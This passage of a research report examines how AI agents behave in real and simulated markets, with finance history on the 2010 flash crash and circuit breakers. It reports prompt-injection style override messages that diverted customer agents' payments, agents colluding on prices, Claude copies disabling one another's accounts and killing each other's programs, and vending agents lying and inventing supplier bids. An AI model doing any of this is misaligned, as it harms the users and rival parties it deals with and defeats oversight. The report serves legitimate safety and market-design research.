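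Governments have also tried taxes and bans. In 2008 China's tax authority applied a 20% income tax to profits from selling virtual currency, and in 2009 two ministries barred people from using game money to buy real goods. A tax has the advantage over a ban of giving the authorities a reason to permit a visible exchange, but it still depends on traders reporting sales that appear as gifts in a game's records.

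Other operators opened an official exchange. In Second Life, a virtual world where users build and sell things, people can trade Linden dollars for US dollars on a market run by the operator, Linden Lab. For years one US dollar bought roughly 250 to 270 Linden dollars, and Linden Lab helped keep the rate steady by adjusting the supply. The exchange made ordinary trade safer, but it also meant that failures inside the world could directly lose people real money. In 2007, after Linden Lab banned gambling, depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Ginko Financial, a bank that other users ran inside Second Life. Ginko limited withdrawals and then failed, owing depositors about $750,000 at the exchange rate of the time. Linden Lab later banned banks without a real-world licence.

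The sum was small, but a narrow exit is supposed to prevent this sequence of events. A rule change inside the market started a run, limits on withdrawals didn't stop it, and people outside lost money. A one-way exchange may be safer. Since 2015, World of Warcraft players have been able to buy a token from the publisher and sell it to other players for game gold. This gives players who want gold a legal alternative to the gold farmers, without letting the players who supply it take out cash.

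Agents could make unofficial exchange easier, because they can find partners and arrange matching payments with almost no effort. The system Tomašev and colleagues propose would have better defences than most game companies have, including verified identities and monitors that look for unusual patterns. Still, the history of games suggests that designers should expect a black market in any agent currency that users can transfer freely and that buys something valuable. Feeding America's shares are easier to protect, since a side deal among 210 known charities would be much easier to notice.

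### How the 2010 crash unfolded

Tomašev and colleagues base their warning about machine speed mainly on the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the crash in a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length and adds an analysis of every trade in E-mini futures, the market where the crash began. E-mini futures are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares.

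Investors were already nervous about European government debt. By early afternoon, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion. Events then moved quickly:

- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When the same fund had made a sale of similar size before, it took about five hours.
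- **2:41 to 2:44.** High-frequency traders, who had bought about 3,300 contracts more than they had sold, sold about 2,000 of them. The price fell by about 3%.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** These traders passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%, and the value of waiting buy orders dropped to $58 million.
- **2:45:28.** The exchange's safety system paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then began to recover.

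The basic mistake in the fund's program was using trading volume as a measure of willing buyers. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then double the volume by reselling contracts to one another, the program sells 3,600, although no new buyers want to hold them. Prices can fall faster and faster this way even when the fund's program and the traders' programs all work as designed.

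The damage also spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems shut down automatically because prices were moving so strangely, and some firms stopped making offers altogether. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at least 60% away from earlier prices, including some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

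High-frequency trading alone does not explain the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts as the most active fast traders and found that the link between their trading and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three days before. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Even combined with slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day, they held fewer than 6,000, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The fast traders behaved normally, but their trading made the market look much deeper than it was. US prosecutors later said that a trader in London had also contributed to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

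The comparison with agents holds in one respect, since simple programs that each followed reasonable rules produced a crash within minutes, and more capable programs could do the same. But E-minis are identical contracts on a single exchange, and prices recovered quickly partly because investors knew roughly what the shares were worth. If thousands of agents negotiate over hotel rooms, datasets and repair work, there may be no common price to fall and no obvious value for it to return to, so a crash might start more slowly and be harder to notice.

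### Halting a market

The five-second pause is the best-known success for circuit breakers. While it lasted, traders could place, change and cancel orders but no trades took place, and the market reopened with an auction to set a new price. But it is only one case, and the price might have turned anyway. The circuit breakers for the whole US market did not trigger that day because the overall fall was too small. Regulators responded with a rule that halted trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

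China's experience was much worse. From 4 January 2016, its exchanges had to stop trading for 15 minutes if the main index rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if the move reached 7%. The index hit both limits on the first day. It hit both again on 7 January, when the whole trading day lasted less than half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

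Economists call the likely reason a magnet effect. Suppose the index is down by 4.5% and you need cash today. If you wait, a halt may stop you from selling, so you sell now, which pushes the index closer to the limit. Others who need cash have the same reason to hurry. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, models how this lowers prices and makes a large fall more likely. China's thresholds were also close together, so after the first halt the index had to fall only another 2% to trigger the second. The rule was not the only cause, though, since Chinese shares kept falling for weeks after the regulator dropped it.

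US markets fared better in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days, triggering a 15-minute halt each time, but never reached the next limit, at 13%. An industry group that studied those days concluded that the halts helped calm trading. Circuit breakers therefore seem to work when their limits are far apart and traders expect to be able to sell again soon. These episodes are few, and each happened during a different kind of panic, so they give only rough guidance on where to set a limit.

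Agents might respond to a known limit more strongly than people do, since they can calculate the risk of a halt and act on it within milliseconds. Hiding the limits, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, should weaken the magnet effect. But agents could estimate the limits from past halts, and hidden limits would make it harder for honest users to plan. A random limit within a published range might be a reasonable compromise.

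The regulators' report also describes the automatic trading pauses that many firms used in 2010. Each pause was sensible for the firm that used it, but when many triggered together, they removed the buyers that the market needed. Similarly, an agent that stops trading in unusual conditions may be safe by itself but make a crash worse when many others stop at the same time.

### Trading in batches

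A halt deals with a crash once it has started, while *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes a change to ordinary trading. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival, so a trader who is a millionth of a second faster can win the whole trade.

Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share at $100.00, and news arrives that makes it worth $100.10. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while ten fast traders try to accept it. If all eleven are equally quick, the market maker loses the race ten times out of eleven, at a loss of 10 cents each time. To cover these losses, it has to offer everyone else slightly worse prices. Consistent with this account, Kirilenko and colleagues found that when the fastest traders in the E-mini market were buying in a given second, prices tended to rise in the next.

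Budish, Cramton and Shim studied the price gap that briefly opens between E-mini futures and a fund that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, faster technology cut the typical duration of these gaps from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each one hardly changed, so traders had spent heavily on speed to compete for about the same money.

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects the orders that arrive within a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and executes them together at a single price. The market maker now usually has time to cancel. If it doesn't, the ten traders have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $100.10 and returns most of the gain to the market maker. A trader who is a ten-thousandth of a second faster benefits only if the news arrives in the last thousandth of the interval.

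The food banks' auctions apply much the same idea at human speed. The designers feared that a large food bank could pay someone to watch the website and bid at the last moment, so they chose sealed bids at fixed times and listed all the food at least two hours beforehand. For agents, batching could remove much of the advantage of faster hardware. Tomašev and colleagues worry about "high-frequency negotiation", in which users with more computing power get better deals by haggling more often. A market that settles requests once a minute would limit that.

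Batching would not help against an agent that negotiates better. It also needs goods that many people want at the same time, such as computing hours, and works less well for a single unusual repair job. Batching alone would not have prevented the crash of 2010, because the fund would still have been selling more than anyone wanted to buy. But it would have made the imbalance easier to see at each auction than in a stream of trades between the same few firms.

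### What financial authorities expect from AI agents

Financial authorities now worry that many agents acting alike could cause a crash like the one in 2010. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. In the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the Committee says the risks from AI are likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", and asks for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank has also begun running simulations that focus on herding, in which many traders make the same move at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

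In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further and called on central banks to adapt quickly to agents in markets and payments (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) describes her fear that agents could cause a meltdown by all responding to one signal in the same way, even if none behaved irrationally. According to Seers (2026), Breeden said that having a human approve every action was "unlikely to be realistic", and that the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches for the whole market. This was a change of position for UK authorities, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

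The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) addresses individual firms. The board coordinates national financial authorities, but its recommendations aren't binding. It proposed 12 practices in June and has since finalised them. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) reports that limits on how much people can review shaped the board's advice on oversight.

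These are warnings about the future and don't yet provide evidence of how agents behave in a crisis. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) lists fraud detection and customer service among the current uses of agents in finance, and neither is likely to start a crash. But good practice at each firm may not be enough once agents trade widely. In 2010 a single seller offered 75,000 contracts, and regulators could identify the seller afterwards. If 1,000 agents built on the same model each sold 75 contracts, the pressure on prices would be the same, but no firm would see anything unusual in its own records.

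A kill switch for the whole market could stop those sales, but if it turned off the agents, it would also turn off potential buyers. The pause in 2010 blocked trades while the exchange continued to accept orders, which gave buyers time to return before the market reopened.

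## Simulated markets and how AI agents behave in them

Several research groups have built artificial markets, put AI agents in them and recorded every message and payment. These experiments can show whether a language model will compare offers properly, believe a dishonest seller or raise its prices when a rival does, which can't be learned from food banks or futures traders. No real customer loses money when these markets fail, and the researchers know what each simulated customer wanted, so they can measure how far an agent fell short.

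### Ordering a meal

In the experiments of Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (November 2025), 100 customer agents order things like food or home improvements from 300 business agents. For example, one customer wants empanadas and agua fresca from a restaurant with free parking. The customer's agent searches a catalogue, writes to some of the restaurants to ask about parking, and pays for an order. Requests are all-or-nothing, so a cheap meal without the parking doesn't satisfy the customer. The measure of success is consumer welfare, which is what the orders were worth to the customers minus what they paid.

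Agents did best when the search returned good matches. When they started with the three best matches, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and two Claude Sonnet models came close to the highest possible welfare score of about 2,200. When they had to write their own queries and work through pages of results, GPT-5 still did nearly as well, but irrelevant businesses confused Qwen3-4b, a small open model. Longer lists of results lowered welfare for every model.

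| Model | Welfare with 3 search results | Welfare with 100 search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,400 (nearer 1,100 on Microsoft's chart) |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred but did worse than when it was given a short list. Whoever ranks the search results in an agent market would therefore have a lot of power over what users get.

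Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. GPT-4o did so every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 80% of the time. These percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so the samples were probably small, but the preference is too strong to be chance. If real agents behaved like this, restaurants would compete to answer quickly instead of offering better food. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed batching for share trading, and it might help here too, because all the offers in a batch would be treated as arriving at the same time.

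Microsoft also let some businesses cheat by claiming fake awards, inventing reviews, warning of food poisoning at competing restaurants, or sending messages that tried to override the customer agent's instructions. None of this changed Claude Sonnet 4's choices, and only the most aggressive messages swayed Gemini 2.5 Flash. With GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4b, the override messages diverted every payment to the cheating business. Fake awards and reviews also misled the two open models. Giving users equal budgets would not reduce this capability gap, since an agent that pays a dishonest business wastes its user's budget. However, Claude Sonnet 4 lost the most welfare when the list of results was long.

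These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably harder to fool. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent chooses between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. The agent isn't warned, but the reports overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts an honest report. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

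### A town where money stops moving

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) tracks money after a customer pays, which is where the restaurant experiment ends. It puts 100 agents in a simulation of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents work shifts, buy food and save, and some own businesses and can set prices and wages. The program accounted for every rupee. Most of the 91 runs used the language model Qwen3.8-27B and lasted two simulated weeks.

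The researchers compared runs with one tourist arriving every two hours to runs with six arriving every hour. This 12-fold increase raised business revenue 4.6-fold, because 50% more businesses made a sale and each of those earned about three times as much. Total wages rose by only 3%, which could easily be chance, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed only about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices at either arrival rate.

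In a human town, busy restaurants would probably raise their prices and compete for staff. The simulated owners could have done both, but agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in a typical run of 28,000 actions. The owners may not have considered these options. Regmi and colleagues suggest a reminder in the owners' prompts might change the result, but they didn't test this.

Money given to the agents also stopped circulating. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, and 13 days later those agents still held 96.7% of it. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. Such hoarding would be a problem for a mission economy if agents had to spend their rewards on suppliers' work. But the town's agents have no users, so they lacked the reason to spend that an agent has when its user gives it a shopping list.

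The agents were also slow to learn from refusals. About 97% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the program limits how many conversations an agent can have at once. In one run the agents hit this limit 3,894 times, got a plain explanation each time, and showed no sign of giving up. A market's designers therefore can't assume that explaining a rule to agents will make them adapt to it.

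Longer runs changed the conclusion about how much agents move up and down the wealth ranking. The ranking had barely changed after two weeks, when the correlation between the first and last rankings was 0.96, where 1 means no change. It was 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26. After two weeks, 21% of agents had moved to a different fifth of the ranking, compared with 46% after 26 weeks. Only four runs lasted 12 weeks and only one lasted 26, but every 12-week run showed more movement than every two-week run. A regulator who ran a two-week pilot might conclude that agents' positions in a market were fixed when they were changing slowly.

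### Sellers that keep prices high

The town's owners mostly left their prices alone, but in smaller simulations where sellers only set prices, the sellers often raise them together. Economists study this with the repeated Bertrand game, in which sellers set their prices at the same time each round and buyers favour the cheaper ones. A seller gains at first by undercutting its rivals, but if they cut their prices too, all the sellers earn less afterwards. Sellers that look far enough ahead may therefore keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

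According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer claim to have run the first experiments on whether language models collude on prices by themselves. Older pricing programs could learn to collude, but they often needed long training, and competitors could exploit them. Fish and her colleagues found that language models also kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The wording of the prompt affected how far above that level prices went.

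Those sellers were nearly identical, which real sellers rarely are. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied sellers that differed in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and saw their own prices, sales and profits but not the formula that determined demand. "Patient" agents were told to maximise profit over a long period, and "short-sighted" ones over a short period.

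| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and an older type of learning program | 2% if the program has stopped learning, 8% if it hasn't |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
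| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A patient agent on a larger model and one on a smaller model | 21% |

Most differences between sellers weakened the collusion, and so did adding a fourth and fifth seller. A capability gap didn't, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Variety among sellers might therefore protect buyers, but only if the sellers have different goals, data or kinds of algorithm, since a mix of large and small language models may not be enough.

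Anthropic ran similar price games with three to eight sellers. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic doesn't report how far prices rose or whether the number of sellers mattered, so it is hard to tell whether these results conflict with the weak collusion among Keppo's five sellers. Making trades visible in a sandbox helps overseers, but it also helps sellers follow one another.

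*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) suggests that prices also depend on how a company connects a model to its market. The study used a market in which the cheapest seller wins every buyer, which should drive prices down almost to cost. Most older learning programs reached that level, though some needed millions of rounds. Language-model agents that saw the full price history and chose one price each round kept prices high when they faced one another. Agents that received only a summary, and chose a set of probabilities from which the next 25 prices were drawn, moved towards the competitive level.

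In some mixed markets, one agent kept its price high while its rival learned to sell just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again, and both prices could stay above cost. So Fish and her colleagues' result holds even in this harsher market, but only for some ways of deploying agents. The more competitive set-up is also cheaper to run because it needs fewer queries to the model, so sellers of low-value goods might choose it, while sellers with large profits to protect might prefer the other. Bichler and colleagues point out that an auditor who looks only at the prompt and the model would miss the difference between the two set-ups.

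### Agents that get in each other's way

In other experiments by Anthropic, agents failed to coordinate when it would have helped. One group had to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A small fee for each request might have prevented this, similar to the fee Tomašev and colleagues propose for duplicate database entries.

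Part of the problem is that copies of one model often make the same choices. When 30 agents began building a computer game together, 18 picked the same name for their branch of the code. This supports Hadfield and Koh's fear about buyers, and the Bank of England's about traders, that many agents could make the same mistake at once. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

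When Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible jobs, they sabotaged one another. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours per run. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The Mythos models often locked the other copies out before making peace, so the more capable models weren't simply gentler.

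These agents shared a machine on which each could lock out the others. The separate software sandboxes that Tomašev and colleagues want would remove that power, so the experiment is better evidence for building sandboxes than for how agents would behave inside them. An agent could still obstruct a rival through the market, for instance by buying up computing time that the rival needs.

Groups of agents were also poor at pooling what they knew. In another test, the facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong choice, while facts known to only one agent each pointed to the right one. Groups running on most models chose correctly in 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts almost always did. Groups running on Mythos 5 reached about 85%. Anthropic tested discussion and voting, not trade. A market might do better, because an agent with private knowledge can profit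 by acting on it.

### Businesses told to make money

An agent running a business can harm people without help from its rivals. Researchers at Harvard Business School asked agents to run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and maximise its profit. They found a "broad pattern" of misconduct, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), and the agents appeared capable of lying, concealing and colluding. In a similar simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 finished the year with a record average balance of $11,182. It also invented supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

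Agents behaved better in *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market. The researchers saw no misconduct when agents tried to maximise net income without a performance target, and no roaster's agent even messaged the rival roaster. An instruction to make money therefore doesn't always lead to fraud or collusion. The pressure on the agents and the opportunities the simulation offers probably also matter.

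*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) measured how often eight models broke constraints in economic tasks that put them under pressure. GLM-5 had the lowest rate, at 8.5% of cases, and GPT-5.4 had a rate of 10.7%. Most of the others fell between 24% and 29%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, reached 40.6%. Even at 8.5%, an agent would have an 83% chance of at least one violation in 20 such cases, if each case were independent. But ordinary business decisions probably put agents under less pressure than cases designed to test them, so the rate in practice could be much lower.

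### Traders that follow the herd

Some trading agents are not language models. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward, to train three types of trader on hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. The reward for the "rational arbitrageur" favoured steady returns, the "manipulator" got a bonus for trading often, and the "herd-follower" got a bonus for buying after prices had risen. Herd-followers had frequent but short spells of heavy losses, while manipulators had fewer but longer ones. The arbitrageurs had the steadiest returns relative to the risk they took.

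This is weak evidence about markets, because each agent traded alone against recorded prices and its trades couldn't move them. The results also come from only one training run per setup. On two of the cryptocurrencies, one version of the arbitrageur learned to hold nothing.

Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, then worked out mathematically what happens when such traders share a market. Suppose that news moves a price by a random amount each hour, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, and that herd-followers push the price 1% in the direction of its last move. After a fall, the price rises only if the news is good enough to outweigh their selling, which happens 15.9% of the time. A run of falls therefore lasts an average of 1/0.159, or about 6.3, hours. If the traders instead push the price 1% against its last move,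 a rise follows a fall 84.1% of the time, and the average run lasts 1.2 hours.

Both markets have the same volatility and trading volume, so a monitor that checks only these can't tell them apart. It has to count how often the price moves in the same direction twice in a row. With the numbers above, 42 hours of data are enough to identify the herd with at most a 1% chance of error. If the herd's push is only a tenth as large as the typical effect of the news, reaching the same accuracy takes about 4,100 hours.

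In this model, an agent that wants to make money never gains by trading against the herd, and trading with it becomes more profitable as more agents do so. In one simulation, the share of learning agents trading with the herd fell from 15% to about 1%. When the share started at 40%, it rose to 98%, and price falls lasted longer. An arbitrageur that seems stable on its own could therefore make a shared market less stable. A market can shorten the falls by paying some traders to take the other side, but Aldridge shows that these traders may all leave at once if too many agents trade with the herd. In one example, the paid traders return only after the capital of the agents trading with the herd drops to less than half the level that drove the paid traders out.

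The result assumes that traders have no outside price to compare with. If they knew roughly what the asset was worth, as investors did with E-mini futures in 2010, some would have a reason to buy after a fall. The cryptocurrency data also showed no clear sign of herding from one hour to the next.

### From simulations to real markets

Microsoft wrote the simulated customer's wishes, including a need for parking, and could therefore tell when an agent had failed to meet them. Real people often can't give an agent such a complete list, so experiments in which agents trade for real people are a better test of how well agents serve their customers.

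The number of agents can also be misleading, because 100 copies of one model are much less varied than 100 people. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b and kept the town the same, median wealth fell by 23% and the share of agents that moved between fifths of the wealth ranking rose by 62%. They found no detectable effect from removing the agents' memory, but tested this with only six matched pairs of runs. Anthropic describes results only for Claude models, and Keppo and colleagues relied mainly on DeepSeek-R1, so their findings may not carry over to other models, or even to the next version of the same one.

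Prompts can matter just as much. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, changing only the period over which two sellers maximised profit raised prices from the competitive level to 22% above it. But Anthropic tried three ways of organising the agents that built computer games, including one with a chief executive, and the games were bad every time. Users will write their own prompts, so a simulation with a single prompt covers only a small part of what a real market would contain.

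Simulations can also mislead when they are too short or very long. Microsoft's market was static, so a restaurant that cheated its customers did not risk losing them later. In the study by Bichler and colleagues, markets made up only of older programs that learn from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. If sellers changed prices once an hour, even 100,000 rounds would take more than 11 years, and buyers would pay the higher prices in the meantime.

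Agents may also do well by exploiting quirks of the program. *Business Arena* (2026), which simulates a cross-border shop, notes that this could affect its own scores. For these reasons, a figure like 22% is a poor forecast of prices in a real market. Simulations are more useful for comparisons, because researchers can run the same market twice and change only one thing, such as whether sellers can see one another's past prices.

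## Simulated markets and the effect of changing the rules

The most direct test of steering is to keep the agents the same and change only the rules. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) does this with four buyers and four sellers. The good is worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the buyers and costs the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each agent can trade once per period. The best outcome is three trades, with a total surplus (value minus cost) of 120.

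Agents running on four models traded under five sets of rules. In a call market, all agents submit sealed offers and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and either accept an existing offer or post their own. In posted-price markets, one side names its prices and the other side accepts or rejects them. In bilateral bargaining, agents meet in random pairs, make one proposal each, and trade if the buyer offers at least what the seller asks.

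| Rules | Share of possible surplus | Trades per period | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 2.55 | Sellers |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 2.42 | Sellers |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 1.52 | Buyers (83.7%) |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 1.41 | Sellers (85.7%) |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 1.91 | Roughly even |

Agents that posted prices gave away most of the gain, apparently because they set prices attractive enough to ensure a trade. Bilateral bargaining did worst, although the prices in completed trades looked reasonable. Random pairing explains only part of this. If every agent had proposed its true value or cost, random pairs would still have captured about 84% of the surplus on average, so cautious proposals lost more of the surplus than bad matches did. This result matters for the hotel example, in which two agents bargain over a room, though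 real agents could each make more than one offer. The call market works much like a frequent batch auction, so batching may have benefits beyond reducing the advantage of speed.

The best rules also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash captured all the surplus in the call market but only 35% in the continuous double auction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 81% in the double auction and 33% in bilateral bargaining. A pilot that used a single model could therefore lead to rules that work badly for agents that run on other models.

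Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found a similar advantage for central procedures in markets without prices, such as school admissions. These procedures generally gave more efficient and more stable matches than free negotiation. (A match is stable if no two parties would both prefer each other to their current partners.) Agents also reported their preferences honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But a procedure in which honesty is provably the best strategy did not always produce more honesty than one without that guarantee.

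### A market for work

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) studied a more complicated market, in which agents hire one another for tasks such as analysing data or editing documents. In its testbed, a program enforces the rules for how agents find work, how they settle payments, which records they can see, and when the market removes them. The agents decide what to bid, whom to hire, how to do the work and how much to pay for it.

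In the basic version, 25 agents run on five models, and each has one of five skills. An agent with a task from its user must hire another agent. Bidders send a sealed price and a plan, and the winner does the work at its own expense. The buyer then inspects the result and pays anything from half the bid to all of it. If the bid is $10, a buyer that wrongly calls good work bad saves $5. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

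Liu and colleagues compared this market with a version in which agents did their own tasks. Trade produced better work, and the value of each completed task, minus computing costs, was 58% higher. Wealth was more equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0.42. But buyers judged middling work poorly and underpaid for 14% of the work that was good enough. Trade also had a fixed cost, because agents use computing power every time they bid, choose or inspect. A contract for a single task wasn't worth this cost, so each contract covered ten similar tasks. Agents may reduce transaction costs, as Shahidi and colleagues expect, but very small deals can still cost more to arrange than they are worth.

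When Liu and colleagues let agents see which family of models their partners belonged to, trade between families fell sharply, and overall quality and wealth did not improve. A register of agents would mainly identify owners, but it could also reduce trade between families if it displayed each agent's model. Liu and colleagues also made competition harsher by removing three agents every three rounds, six times the normal rate. Both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell.

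### An elected leader with real power

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) tests whether a market develops among agents that start without one. Six identical agents start with 38 units of energy. Each uses 3 units a day, plus 0.08 for every call to its language model, and stops permanently when it runs out. The only source of new energy is three cybersecurity puzzles a day, which yield 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents can talk, vote and give one another energy, but they are not told to trade.

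In a single test world without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages but never transferred any energy. In 12 worlds with puzzles, they made 86 transfers, about 30 of which kept the recipient running for another day. Across all 24 worlds with puzzles, they made 20 loans and traded votes for access to puzzles eight times. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support, but gave the puzzles to others after winning and later admitted breaking the promise. These arrangements were rare and depended on the model. Two worlds running on GPT produced 12 of the 20 loans, and in the worlds that can be compared by model, all the vote trades came from DeepSeek.

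The main experiment varied what a leader could do. In six worlds, the agents elected a leader who assigned the puzzles. In another six, they held the same elections, but the program assigned the puzzles at random.

| Measure | Leader without power | Effect of giving the leader power |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which nobody received a puzzle assignment | not given here | 2.7 fewer |
| Longest time an agent went without a puzzle | 5.7 days | 1.5 days shorter |
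| Inequality index | not given here | 0.085 higher |

The index is the average of two Gini coefficients, one for the number of puzzles each agent received and one for the energy it held. Almost all of the increase came from energy. Leaders assigned more of the work to themselves, and they may have kept the puzzles with the highest rewards, which wouldn't be visible in a count of puzzles. The increase was 0.122 with GPT and 0.047 with DeepSeek.

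This trade-off may be avoidable in a market. With three puzzles and six agents, a rota would give every agent a puzzle every second day, so nobody would miss more than one day in a row. Zhang and Shang compared the leader only with random assignment, so their result doesn't show that reliable allocation requires someone who can favour themselves.

### A written ban and an enforced one

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Each firm gains by producing more, but the firms would earn more together if they all produced less.

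Pierucci and colleagues used this game to test their governance graph in a companion experiment. Two agents each run a firm that makes two products. Each firm can make one product for $40 and the other for $50, and its rival has the opposite costs. In an earlier experiment, agents in this position often divided the market, with each taking over the product it could make more cheaply.

Three versions of the market ran 90 times each, with six combinations of models. The first had no rule. In the second, the prompt banned collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that decisions might be monitored. In the third, a program looked for signs of collusion and imposed penalties. These began with a warning, followed by fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profits, and a firm that persisted could be suspended. Firms that diversified could return to good standing.

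| Measure | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (a score of 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Penalties lowered the score for all six combinations of models. Under the ban, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. The threat of penalties was rarely enough by itself, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. The program also sent the agents a notice every round with their status and advice to diversify, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the advice.

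A more serious problem is that the score measures how much each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, but not what buyers pay. In this market, the price of a product is $100 minus 50 cents for each unit the two firms make. The table applies this formula and the study's scoring scale to four possible outcomes.

| Each firm's output of its cheaper product and its other product | Price | Profit per firm | Collusion score |
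|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (ordinary competition) | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (a divided market) | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| 38 and 22 | $70.00 | $1,580 | 0 |

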